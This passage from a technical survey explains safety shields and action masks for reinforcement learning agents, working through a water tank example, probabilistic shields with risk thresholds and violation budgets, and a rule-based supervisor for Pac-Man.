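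A second automaton, the *abstraction*, specifies how fast the water can rise or fall, which the formula does not. It divides the tank into 100 one-litre bands and lists the possible changes between them. With the valve open, the level rises by at least $1 - 1 = 0$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$ litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by at most 1 litre per second. The abstraction leaves out the heater because no rule refers to it. It records whether each change is possible, but not how probable it is.

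Six valve states and 100 bands give 600 combinations. An error state and a "paradise" state, which stands for anything impossible under the abstraction, bring the total to 602.

These are the positions in a *safety game* between the controller and the environment. Each second, the environment picks any new level that the abstraction allows, and the controller then sets the valve. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. A controller that wins against the worst possible flow is safe with any other flow.

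### Working backwards to 93 and 4 litres

The *winning region* contains the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm works backwards from a set that contains only the error state. It keeps adding states from which the environment can move the game into the set whatever the controller does, until there are none left to add. The states outside the set form the winning region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

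Near the bottom of the tank, the calculation goes like this:

1. The valve has been closed for two seconds and the tank holds between 1 and 2 litres. The valve must stay closed for another second, and the level may drop below 1. The algorithm adds this state to the losing set.
2. The valve has been closed for one second and the tank holds between 2 and 3 litres. The valve must stay closed, and a second later the tank may be in the state from step 1. The algorithm adds this state as well.
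3. The valve has been open for at least three seconds and the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres. Closing the valve may lead to the state from step 2, but leaving it open does not. The state therefore remains in the winning region, and the shield forbids closing the valve there.

The same reasoning gives the exact limits. A valve that closes at level $\ell$ must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so $\ell - 3 \ge 1$ and $\ell$ must be at least 4. A valve that opens at level $\ell$ must stay open for three seconds, during which the tank can gain 6 litres, so $\ell + 6 \le 99$ and $\ell$ can be at most 93.

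These limits apply when the valve changes its setting. A valve that is already open and free to close can stay open at levels up to 97 litres, because one more second adds at most 2 litres. A closed valve that is free to open can stay closed at levels down to 2 litres.

The specification contains none of these numbers. To make the valve keep each setting for ten seconds, an engineer would change that rule and run the algorithm again, and the limits would become 79 and 11. Checking only whether the next second is safe would not be enough. If the valve opened a second ago and the tank now holds 96 litres, another second of inflow is still safe, but the valve must then stay open for one more second, which may take the tank over the limit.

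### Masking and replacing actions

Once the algorithm has computed the winning region $W$, the shield allows only the actions that lead from the current state to a state in $W$. Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield *preemptive* if it masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and *post-posed* if it replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The valve has only two settings, so a post-posed shield always replaces an unsafe setting with the other one.

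Krasowski and colleagues describe how masking works inside common algorithms. If the agent picks actions at random from a probability distribution, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest to sum to one. If the agent estimates the value of each action, it must also leave out forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise it may let the tank fill up because it expects a high reward from an action that the shield will not allow.

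Replacement works even with an agent that has already been trained without the shield. But if the shield always substitutes the same fallback during training, the agent gets a lot of experience with that action and little with other safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This makes no difference for a valve with two settings but helps a robot that can move in four directions.

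### What the agent learns from a replaced action

Suppose the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open for a while. The agent chooses to close it, but the shield keeps it open. As with the drone that had to hover, the agent should credit the reward to the action carried out, here "open". It is less clear how, if at all, the agent should update its value estimate for "close".

One option is to punish the agent for choosing "close", so that it learns to avoid this action at low levels without ever running the tank dry. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the final policy has no unsafe actions. The other option is to give "close" the same reward as "open". The agent then has no reason to prefer either at 3 litres and may keep choosing "close" indefinitely. The shield corrects this choice, but if someone removes the shield after training, the same choice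 can empty the tank. The shield therefore has to stay on with either option.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) is less strict, allowing engineers to discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or to keep it as a run-time monitor if that policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding it seems reasonable only if someone has checked that the agent chooses safe actions in every state without the shield. An agent that received full reward for actions it never carried out would probably fail this check.

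The best update also depends on the learning algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues note that learning from the executed action suits *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that the learned policy did not choose. *On-policy* algorithms are designed for experience from the current learned policy, so the shield's actions do not fit. For them, it may be better to record the agent's original choice with the reward that followed.

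With continuous actions, such as the force on a cart, replacing unsafe actions can stop learning altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses *action aliasing*, in which many different unsafe choices lead to the same safe action, so the agent can't learn which of them was closest to being acceptable. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's choice and the action carried out. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 4 of 10 training runs on a cart with a pole stalled from the start without such a penalty. With the penalty, 1 of 10 stalled when the agent learned values for the executed actions, and none stalled when it learned values for the actions it had proposed.

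Goodall and Belardinelli avoid choosing the size of a penalty by giving rejected actions a value of zero, the lowest possible value when all rewards are zero or positive. The agent then learns to prefer any safe action that earns a positive reward.

### What the proofs guarantee

The shield always leaves the agent at least one action and never lets the game reach the error state. The game starts in the winning region, and from every state in that region, whatever level the environment picks, at least one action keeps the game in the region. The shield allows only such actions, and the error state is outside the region. This proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how well it has learned so far, so the guarantee holds from the first second of training.

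The proof assumes that the abstraction includes everything the real tank can do. It also requires a safe starting state, so the tank cannot start with 2 litres in it and a valve that closed a second ago.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield forbids an action only when it has to. Suppose it forbids closing the valve at 3 litres. The environment must then have some sequence of moves, all allowed by the abstraction, that leads to a violation whatever the controller does next. If every move allowed by the abstraction has some positive probability in the actual tank, closing the valve at 3 litres risks running the tank dry. The shield's information doesn't rule out such a tank, and any shield that permitted the action would be unsafe for it.

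The shield's interference is minimal only with respect to the abstraction. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres is safe, since the level can drop only to 1.5, but the shield still forbids it. Minimal interference can also make the agent perform worse. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such shields do not step in until the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force it into safe but far from optimal behaviour. An earlier, gentler correction might reduce performance less.

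The convergence argument treats the tank and the shield together as another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. This requires that the agent can observe the shield's state and that the way the shield chooses substitute actions doesn't change over time. An agent that saw only the water level couldn't tell why the shield sometimes overruled "close" at 50 litres and sometimes didn't, because that depends on when the valve last moved. Rules that refer only to the present, such as "never hit a wall", usually don't require the agent to observe anything extra.

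### Tests on small problems

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a desktop computer. The 2018 conference version of the paper replaced the Atari game *Seaquest* with a version of *Pac-Man*.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations; faster learning |
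| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations; best path found in one of four versions |
| Car driving around a block | No contact with walls | 2 s | No crashes; faster learning |
| *Seaquest* (submarine) | Surface before oxygen runs out; otherwise surface only with a rescued diver | Not reported | No violations; about the same score |
| Water tank | The four rules above | Under 1 s | Optimal behaviour reached much sooner |
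| *Pac-Man* in a 5×18 maze | No collision with the ghost | Under 7 s | Maze cleared from the first episode |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. In the larger grid, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. This is the opposite of the cart-and-pole result, so whether a penalty helps seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

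Some of the faster learning probably comes from extra updates, which have little to do with safety. An unshielded robot updates its estimate for one action at a time. When the shield rejects a robot's choice, the robot updates its estimates for at least two actions at once, and for up to four if it submitted a ranking of three.

The tests also gave the shields accurate information. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The results therefore show that shields work when the model and the facts are right, but provide little evidence about what happens otherwise. Goodall and Belardinelli returned to *Seaquest* in 2026 with a shield that learns its own model of the game. One of their rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps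 of picking up a diver, which takes a 31-state automaton to count the steps. Their agent earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate, but a shield with an exact model guarantees no violations.

### When the abstraction is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, because something has to determine which actions are safe in which states. They add that building the abstract model is worth the effort because the agent also tends to learn faster.

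The reply is partly convincing. The model can be very rough, and the tank's abstraction contains little more than four flow rates, but those rates have to be correct. If the valve wears out and lets in 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can add 7.5 litres, and the tank overflows even though the shield has worked as designed. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a key limitation of existing shields, which treat the abstraction as fixed and correct, and proposes repairing the specification when its assumptions fail.

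An engineer can protect against such errors by assuming a wider range. With an assumed inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would let the valve open only when the tank held at most 90 litres. It would then remain correct for the worn valve, but the agent would have a smaller working range. If the assumed range is too wide, there may be no winning region. Other shields use probabilities or learn the dynamics from experience, which makes them less conservative but weakens the guarantee.

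The construction also behaves badly when the abstraction is wrong. If the level jumps by 4 litres in one second, the game enters the paradise state, where the controller wins whatever happens next. This makes sense in the proof, because the controller only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. In operation, however, the shield permits every action from then on, just when something unexpected has happened. In a real installation, engineers would need to add an alarm and a fallback for this case.

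### Rules about the past

A shield can also take a lot of computation to build. In *Pure Past Action Masking*, a 2023 talk, Alechina explains that the size of the safety automaton can be *double exponential* in the length $n$ of the formula. It can grow like $2^{2^n}$, which is 256 for $n = 3$, 65,536 for $n = 4$ and about 4.3 billion for $n = 5$. The size of the game is the size of the automaton times the size of the abstraction, and the agent has to learn in this larger state space. This is the worst case, and many rules need much smaller automata. If the tank's valve had to keep each setting for ten seconds, the automaton would have 20 states instead of six, and the game about 2,000.

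Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid the game by writing rules that refer only to the past. Each action has its own formula, and the agent may take the action if the formula is true now. The formulas use $Y\,p$ for "$p$ was true at the previous step" and $p\,S\,q$ for "$q$ was true at some point, and $p$ has been true since". For the tank, they give

$$\begin{aligned}
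\varphi_{\text{open}} &= \text{level} \le 93 \wedge (\text{close} \rightarrow Y\,\text{close} \wedge YY\,\text{close}) \\
\varphi_{\text{close}} &= \text{level} \ge 4 \wedge (\text{open} \rightarrow Y\,\text{open} \wedge YY\,\text{open})
\end{aligned}$$

The valve may open, for example, if the level is at most 93 and the valve, if closed, has been closed for three steps.

Such formulas take little computation to check. Whether $p\,S\,q$ is true now depends only on whether $p$ and $q$ are true now and whether $p\,S\,q$ was true one step ago. The program can therefore store one true-or-false value for each part of the formula and discard the rest of the history. The agent observes these values too, so the number of features it observes grows only in proportion to the length of the rules. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent with such a mask can still learn the best behaviour that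 the rules allow. They also prove that for every shield there is a mask that restricts the agent in the same way, as long as the mask has access to the state of the abstraction. Alechina cautions that the equivalent formulas can be very large.

Varricchione and colleagues tested the masks on two small problems. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests and must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone twice. They compared the mask with a *restraining bolt*, which gives the agent extra reward for following the rules. The agent with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, while the masked agent could not break them and also learned to serve everyone sooner. In the second problem, a boat earns points for reaching checkpoints in the clockwise direction. An agent without the mask learned to move back and forth over a single checkpoint instead of going around the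 track. The mask allowed the boat to move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, with similar rules for the other directions, and the masked agent learned to complete laps. These rules come close to describing the route, so the mask provided much of the guidance that was supposed to come from the reward.

Masks save computation by leaving the planning to the designer. Someone had to work out the numbers 93 and 4 in the tank's formulas beforehand, whereas the shield derives them from the flow rates. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend masks when it is easy to see which actions the safety rules affect, or when no abstraction is available.

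The tank's formulas contain a mistake. They apply the level limits of 93 and 4 litres at every step, even when the valve keeps its setting. Suppose the valve closes at 4 litres and the level drops to 3 a second later. The mask now forbids "close" because the level is below 4 and "open" because the valve has been closed for only one second, so the agent has no permitted action. The theorems still hold because they assume that at least one action is always available, but the tank's formulas do not meet that assumption. A correct mask would apply the limits of 93 and 4 only when the valve changes its setting, and limits of 97 and 2 when it could change but doesn't.

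## Limits on probability: shields for uncertain grid worlds

The water tank's shield forbids every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On an icy slope above a pool of lava, almost any step could end in the lava, so such a shield might leave the agent with no allowed moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced probabilistic shields, which accept a small risk by allowing an action if the probability of a violation stays within a threshold that the designer chooses.

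Using such a shield has mostly required expertise in formal verification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields with an older tool, Tempest, and connects them to Gymnasium, an interface used by many reinforcement learning programs. The paper also provides MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries.

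### A model, a query and a threshold

A user of TempestPy supplies three things:

```
model="symbolic_mdp.prism"
property="Pmin=? [ F<=15 \"unsafe\" ]"
threshold=0.05
```

The model file describes an MDP in the modelling language PRISM. Like the tank's abstraction, it includes only what matters for safety, but it also gives the probability of each transition. The query is written in a probabilistic temporal logic. `F<=15 "unsafe"` means the agent reaches an unsafe state within 15 steps, and `Pmin=?` stands for the lowest probability of this that any learned policy could achieve. The threshold is the highest risk the shield allows for a single action.

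TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. An owner can therefore change the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 without repeating the computation. Unlike a new cost limit, the new threshold applies immediately.

### The risk of an action

For a query with a horizon of $h$ steps, the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{h-1}(s'),$$

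where $V_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ in the remaining $h-1$ steps. The formula assumes that the agent takes action $a$ once and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield admits the actions whose risk is at most the threshold $\delta$. If there are none, it admits only the actions with the lowest risk. If the shield replaces actions instead of masking them, the user also chooses the fallback, which can be the least risky action or the safe action with the highest estimated value.

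Suppose the lava borders a wide slope of ice. At each step, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slips one row towards the lava with probability 0.1. With no limit on the number of steps, the safest behaviour is to walk straight away from the lava, and the probability of ever touching it from row $d$ is then $(1/9)^d$. Walking sideways along row $d$ for one step has a risk of

$$0.1 \cdot (1/9)^{d-1} + 0.9 \cdot (1/9)^d = 1.8/9^d,$$

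which is 20 percent in row 1, 2.2 percent in row 2, 0.25 percent in row 3 and 0.03 percent in row 4. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the agent from walking along rows 1 and 2, and a threshold of 0.001 adds row 3.

An agent in row 3 can still slip into row 2, where even walking straight away from the lava has a risk of 0.012. Every action there exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the shield allows only the walk away from the lava. The threshold therefore limits the agent's choices, but it can't prevent slips into states where every choice is too risky.

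### From observations to model states

The agent may observe an image or a list of coordinates, while the shield needs a state of the PRISM model. The user writes a function that translates an observation into a value for each variable in the model. When the model is coarser than the environment, the function has to round.

The computed risks are correct only for the state that this function returns. If a programming error places the agent one row further from the lava than it really is, the shield looks up a risk of 0.25 percent for a walk whose actual risk is 2.2 percent. The shield then allows the walk, and nothing raises an error. Rounding a position to the nearest row can cause the same problem, so it is safer to round towards the lava.

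MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model directly from the grid world, so users don't have to translate it themselves. This makes it useful for learning about shields, but its experiments cannot measure how often people get the translation wrong.

### Lava and a patrolling adversary

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two grid worlds, averaging five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal near lava, and slippery tiles push it north or south with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

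In the second world, the agent must avoid an adversary that patrols a fixed route. The model is a game in which the adversary may make the worst possible moves, and the threshold is zero, as with the water tank. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

TempestPy stores every state of the model separately, which restricts it to small problems. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by computing risks while the agent runs. A robot in a corridor, for example, has until the next junction to compute which turns are safe. Their tests on a two-player version of the game *Snake* also support keeping the shield after training. In most experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely without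 it than agents that had never had one. This happened even when the agents had received negative rewards for the actions the shield blocked.

### Twenty acceptable steps

Imagine a ledge where each step carries a 5 percent risk of falling, next to a safe path that the agent can join at any time. The ledge is shorter, so the agent prefers it. A step along the ledge ends in a fall with probability 0.05. Otherwise the agent could move to the safe path, where the risk is zero. By the definition above, the risk of the step is

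$$0.05 \cdot 1 + 0.95 \cdot 0 = 0.05,$$

which equals the threshold, so the shield admits the step. The same calculation applies at the next step, and the shield admits that one too. After 20 steps, the agent has survived with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

The 5 percent threshold doesn't limit the agent's total chance of falling within the query's 15 steps, which is 54 percent on the ledge. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this holds only for each action if the agent then behaves as safely as possible, which it doesn't have to do. Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the problem, since an agent that takes a 1 percent risk at each of 100 steps has a 37 percent chance of surviving.

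A longer horizon helps only when the agent cannot turn back. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent chooses between two roads and must follow its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk at every step. Without a shield, the final learned policy was unsafe in 40 percent of episodes. A shield with a horizon of 100 steps counts all of this risk at the junction, and agents with such shields took the safe road. If the risk is the same at every step, a shield with a horizon of five steps would have counted a risk of only about 2.5 percent. On the ledge, a longer horizon does not help, because the safest continuation is always to leave.

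The shield also does not account for the risk an agent has already taken. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, one version produced a final learned policy that was unsafe in 8.2 percent of episodes, above the 5 percent threshold. Often no action met the threshold, so the shield had to allow the least risky ones.

### Why counting past risk is not enough

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield that sees only the current run cannot both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. The obvious remedy of keeping a running total of the risk taken so far therefore cannot do both.

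Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the specification allows a 50 percent chance of death. An agent that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always dies. When an agent in the left room tries to take the fatal door, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with an agent that would have taken the safe door on the right. If it doesn't, it has to block the fatal door on the right to stop agents that would take both, and it then interferes with an agent that takes the fatal door only on the right.

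Heck and colleagues describe two compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in the branches that did not occur. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let an unsafe one exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those branches. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. They also construct shields that start restrictive and add permissions one at a time, checking after each addition that even the least safe agent the shield allows still meets the limit. These shields were much more permissive than the pessimistic one, but they may need a large record of past decisions.

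### A violation budget for the whole run

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability of a violation over the whole run. The agent starts with a *violation budget* $p$, the highest probability of a violation that the specification allows. With each action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed the agent's current budget.

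An agent that falls off the ledge has certainly violated the rule, so that outcome needs a budget of 1. If an agent with a budget of 0.05 takes one step on the ledge, its remaining budget $v$ must satisfy $0.05 \cdot 1 + 0.95\,v \le 0.05$, so $v$ is zero and the agent must then move to the safe path. A budget of 0.10 covers two steps on the ledge, which carry a total risk of 9.75 percent. It covers a third only if the agent takes that step with a small probability.

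The budgets also provide the information that was missing after the coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right one, or the reverse, since the average is 0.5 either way. The shield can then block the fatal door in the room with a budget of 0. This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields have access only to the agent's actions and not to its plans for other branches.

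The word "robust" refers to a second change. In a *robust MDP*, each action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. For the ledge, the set might contain every fall probability between 3 and 8 percent. The shield assumes the worst value in each set, so a budget of 0.10 now covers one step on the ledge instead of two. If $y$ is the current budget, $\pi(a)$ the probability with which the agent picks action $a$, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ the set for that action and $v_a(s')$ the budget assigned to next state $s'$, the rule is

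$$\sum_a \pi(a) \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v_a(s') \;\le\; y .$$

Each $v_a(s')$ must be at least $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the violation probability that the agent can still achieve from $s'$ in the worst case. The agent therefore always has enough budget left to continue.

### Soundness and optimality

The soundness theorem states that every agent that obeys this rule violates the specification with probability at most $p$, whichever transition probabilities in the sets are correct. This holds because the budget starts at $p$, its average never grows, and every violation uses up a budget of 1.

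The optimality theorem states that the shield costs the agent little or no reward compared with the best safe behaviour. If total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most $2B\varepsilon$, with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{e}{e + p - \beta_0},$$

where $e$ is the largest error in the bound $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ is its value at the start. With exact values, $e$ is zero and the agent loses nothing. With $p = 0.05$, $\beta_0 = 0.01$ and an error of only 0.001, the guaranteed loss is already about 5 percent of $B$, so a tight budget requires an accurate calculation.

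Optimality also requires that the abstraction's history determine the full history of the environment. This is true if the abstraction leaves nothing out, but it can fail when the shield ignores something random that affects the reward. Soundness does not require this assumption.

### Learning the sets from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the sets from data. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator, count the outcomes and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Five falls in 100 attempts give a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The upper end exceeds a budget of 0.10, so the budget allows no steps on the ledge. With 500 falls in 10,000 attempts, which few people would collect outside a simulator, the interval stays within half a percentage point of 5 percent.

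All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be far more reliable than 95 percent. A model with 4,624 states has over 21 million pairs of states for each action, and every pair needs an interval unless the user already knows which transitions are possible. Samples also can't prove that a transition never happens. Without that knowledge, the method needs a minimum probability for any transition that exists, so that enough samples make it unlikely that a transition has been missed.

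The final guarantee contains two probabilities. The intervals contain the true values with 95 percent confidence, and if they do, the agent violates the rule with probability at most $p$. If the intervals are wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the agent.

The researchers tested the method on six problems:

| Problem | Rule | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
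| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| *Pac-Man* | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
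| Slippery *Pac-Man* | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

Experiments compared the robust shields with a shield that knew the exact probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. The robust shields met the required probability in the tests. The shield based on observed frequencies often missed it with small and moderate samples, although its agents often earned more reward. As the samples grew to as many as 20,000 per action and state, agents using the robust shields earned rewards close to those earned with exact knowledge. With too few samples, some problems had no robust shield because the intervals were so wide that no behaviour was safe in the worst case.

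Several of the required probabilities are low, and an agent that hits a bomb in almost half of its runs would still pass. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, which is too few to distinguish 95 percent from 99 percent, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measurements. The program also added the same margin to every state's minimum to simplify the choice of budgets. This keeps the agent safe but may reduce its reward.

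### Learning the model during training

Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator that can start from any state. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that the agent can start from the usual initial state and that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their program estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

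A cautious shield can stop the agent from collecting the data needed to improve the shield's risk estimates. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 percent and the threshold is 20 percent. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, so the agent never learns whether the true risk is below the threshold, at 12 percent for example. An optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows the action. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use robust shields, but in the 5 percent of steps where the agent explores at random, they let it choose any action, even a blocked one. The shield therefore doesn't guarantee safety during training, even for a single action.

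In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the unshielded agent's final learned policy crashed in 99 percent of episodes and earned a reward of 30.4. A shield with the true probabilities reduced crashes to 4.5 percent and the reward to 19.9. One of the robust shields that learned during training prevented all crashes, which was safer than the specification required, but its agent did the task poorly, with a reward of −2.6.

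*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shielding program that starts without any model of the environment. The program records the agent's actions and what follows, and merges situations that appear to behave alike. If an action led to a crash in one situation, the shield can block it in a similar one where the agent has never tried it. To avoid merging too readily, the program merges situations only when they share a sufficiently long sequence of matching behaviour.

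The shield treats untried actions as safe unless it has evidence against them. This resembles the tank's paradise state, except that the agent spends early training in it. Usually the agent must make a mistake at least once before the shield can detect similar ones.

Across seven tasks, with 30 training runs each, dynamic shields produced the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour. They cut the number of these episodes by about 77 percent in a car-racing task, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a small grid with another robot. In that grid, the share of safe test episodes fell from 80 to 73 percent, possibly because the shield had blocked useful exploration. In a taxi task, the share rose from 57 to 100 percent.

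Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe if the learned model includes everything the real system can do. They expect the model to be this complete only in the limit, after the agent has explored every action the shield allows in episodes long enough to reach every state. Their proof also requires that the same actions and observed disturbances always produce the same result. They therefore removed all randomness from the test tasks except what the shield could observe, such as the water flowing in and out of a tank. A hidden fault that occasionally kept the tank's valve from closing would violate this requirement.

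## Pac-Man under conflicting rules of different priority

When no action meets a probabilistic shield's threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. This choice is simple because the shield compares only one kind of harm. An agent with several rules can reach a state where each action breaks a different rule, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule the agent should break.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem with *Pac-Man*. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 97 food pellets while a blue and an orange ghost wander at random. He earns 10 points for each pellet and loses 1 for each step. Clearing the maze adds 500 points, and running into a ghost subtracts 500 and ends the game. Eating either of two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points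 each. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

### Obligations, permissions and definitions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation. $O(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so $F(p) = O(\neg p)$. An action has *weak permission* if no rule forbids it, which is the opposite of default deny. It has *strong permission* if a rule expressly allows it, overriding a prohibition.

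Standard deontic logic, the oldest version, fails when obligations conflict. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give the example of a mother who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but whose child now needs to go to hospital. She cannot do both, and in standard deontic logic two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory.

The rules also need definitions, because Pac-Man's program represents only positions, whether the ghosts are scared, and five actions (north, south, east, west and stop), none of which is called "eating". A *constitutive* rule, also called a counts-as rule, defines eating in terms of what the program represents. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and close enough to the cell to the north.

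Definitions can build on each other. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives a "benevolent" Pac-Man a single duty, to be benevolent at all times. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. This has the same effect as forbidding Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, but a designer can extend the protection to orange ghosts by adding one definition, without changing the duty.

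### Rules that give way to other rules

A *defeasible* rule holds unless something overrides it. Suppose a self-driving car may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe to do so. Turning right counts as proceeding, so the prohibition covers it too:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \text{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{right} \\
r_2 &: \text{red} \wedge \text{safe} \leadsto_O \text{right}
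\end{aligned}$$

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule. The wavy arrow marks a *defeater*, which can block a conclusion but cannot create an obligation. When the turn is safe, $r_2$ blocks the prohibition, so the car may turn right but doesn't have to. To make the turn obligatory when a police officer waves the car to the right, the designer could add the rule $r_3: \text{officer} \Rightarrow_O \text{right}$ and rank it above $r_1$, written $r_3 > r_1$. *Strict* rules, written with a plain arrow, have no exceptions.

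The theorem prover SPINdle works out which obligations hold. It concludes $O(p)$ if an applicable rule supports $p$ and every rule against $p$ either does not apply or ranks below an applicable rule for $p$. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither ranks higher, SPINdle draws neither conclusion. Its running time is proportional to the size of the rule set, so it can run before every move.

### When every move may break a rule

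The *normative supervisor* of Neufeld and colleagues places this prover between the game and a trained agent. Like an action mask, it removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a state from a vegan game where the supervisor removes every action.

In this example calculation, Pac-Man is at (5, 5) in a corridor with walls to the north and south. One scared ghost is directly east at (6, 5), and another is around a corner to the northwest at (4, 6).

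1. The supervisor turns the positions into facts and lists the available actions, which are east, west and stop.
2. It checks which ghosts are at most one cell from where each action would put Pac-Man. Moving east leads to the first ghost's cell. Moving west leads to (4, 5), which the second ghost could enter. If Pac-Man stops, the first ghost could move onto its cell.
3. Each action therefore counts as eating a ghost, and the prover concludes that all three are forbidden.
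4. With no compliant action left, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each action in turn, adds the assumption that this action is obligatory, runs the prover again and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{rules applied} - \text{rules defeated}.$$

Each action defeats one of the three prohibitions and leaves the other two in place, so it scores $2 - 1 = 1$. (The remaining rules add the same amount to every score.) The actions tie, so the supervisor allows all three, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward. The supervisor also saves a report of the violation.

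If the second ghost were at (4, 5), directly to the west, four prohibitions would apply, because both ghosts could reach Pac-Man if it stopped. Stopping would score $2 - 2 = 0$ and moving in either direction would score $3 - 1 = 2$, so the supervisor would rule out stopping.

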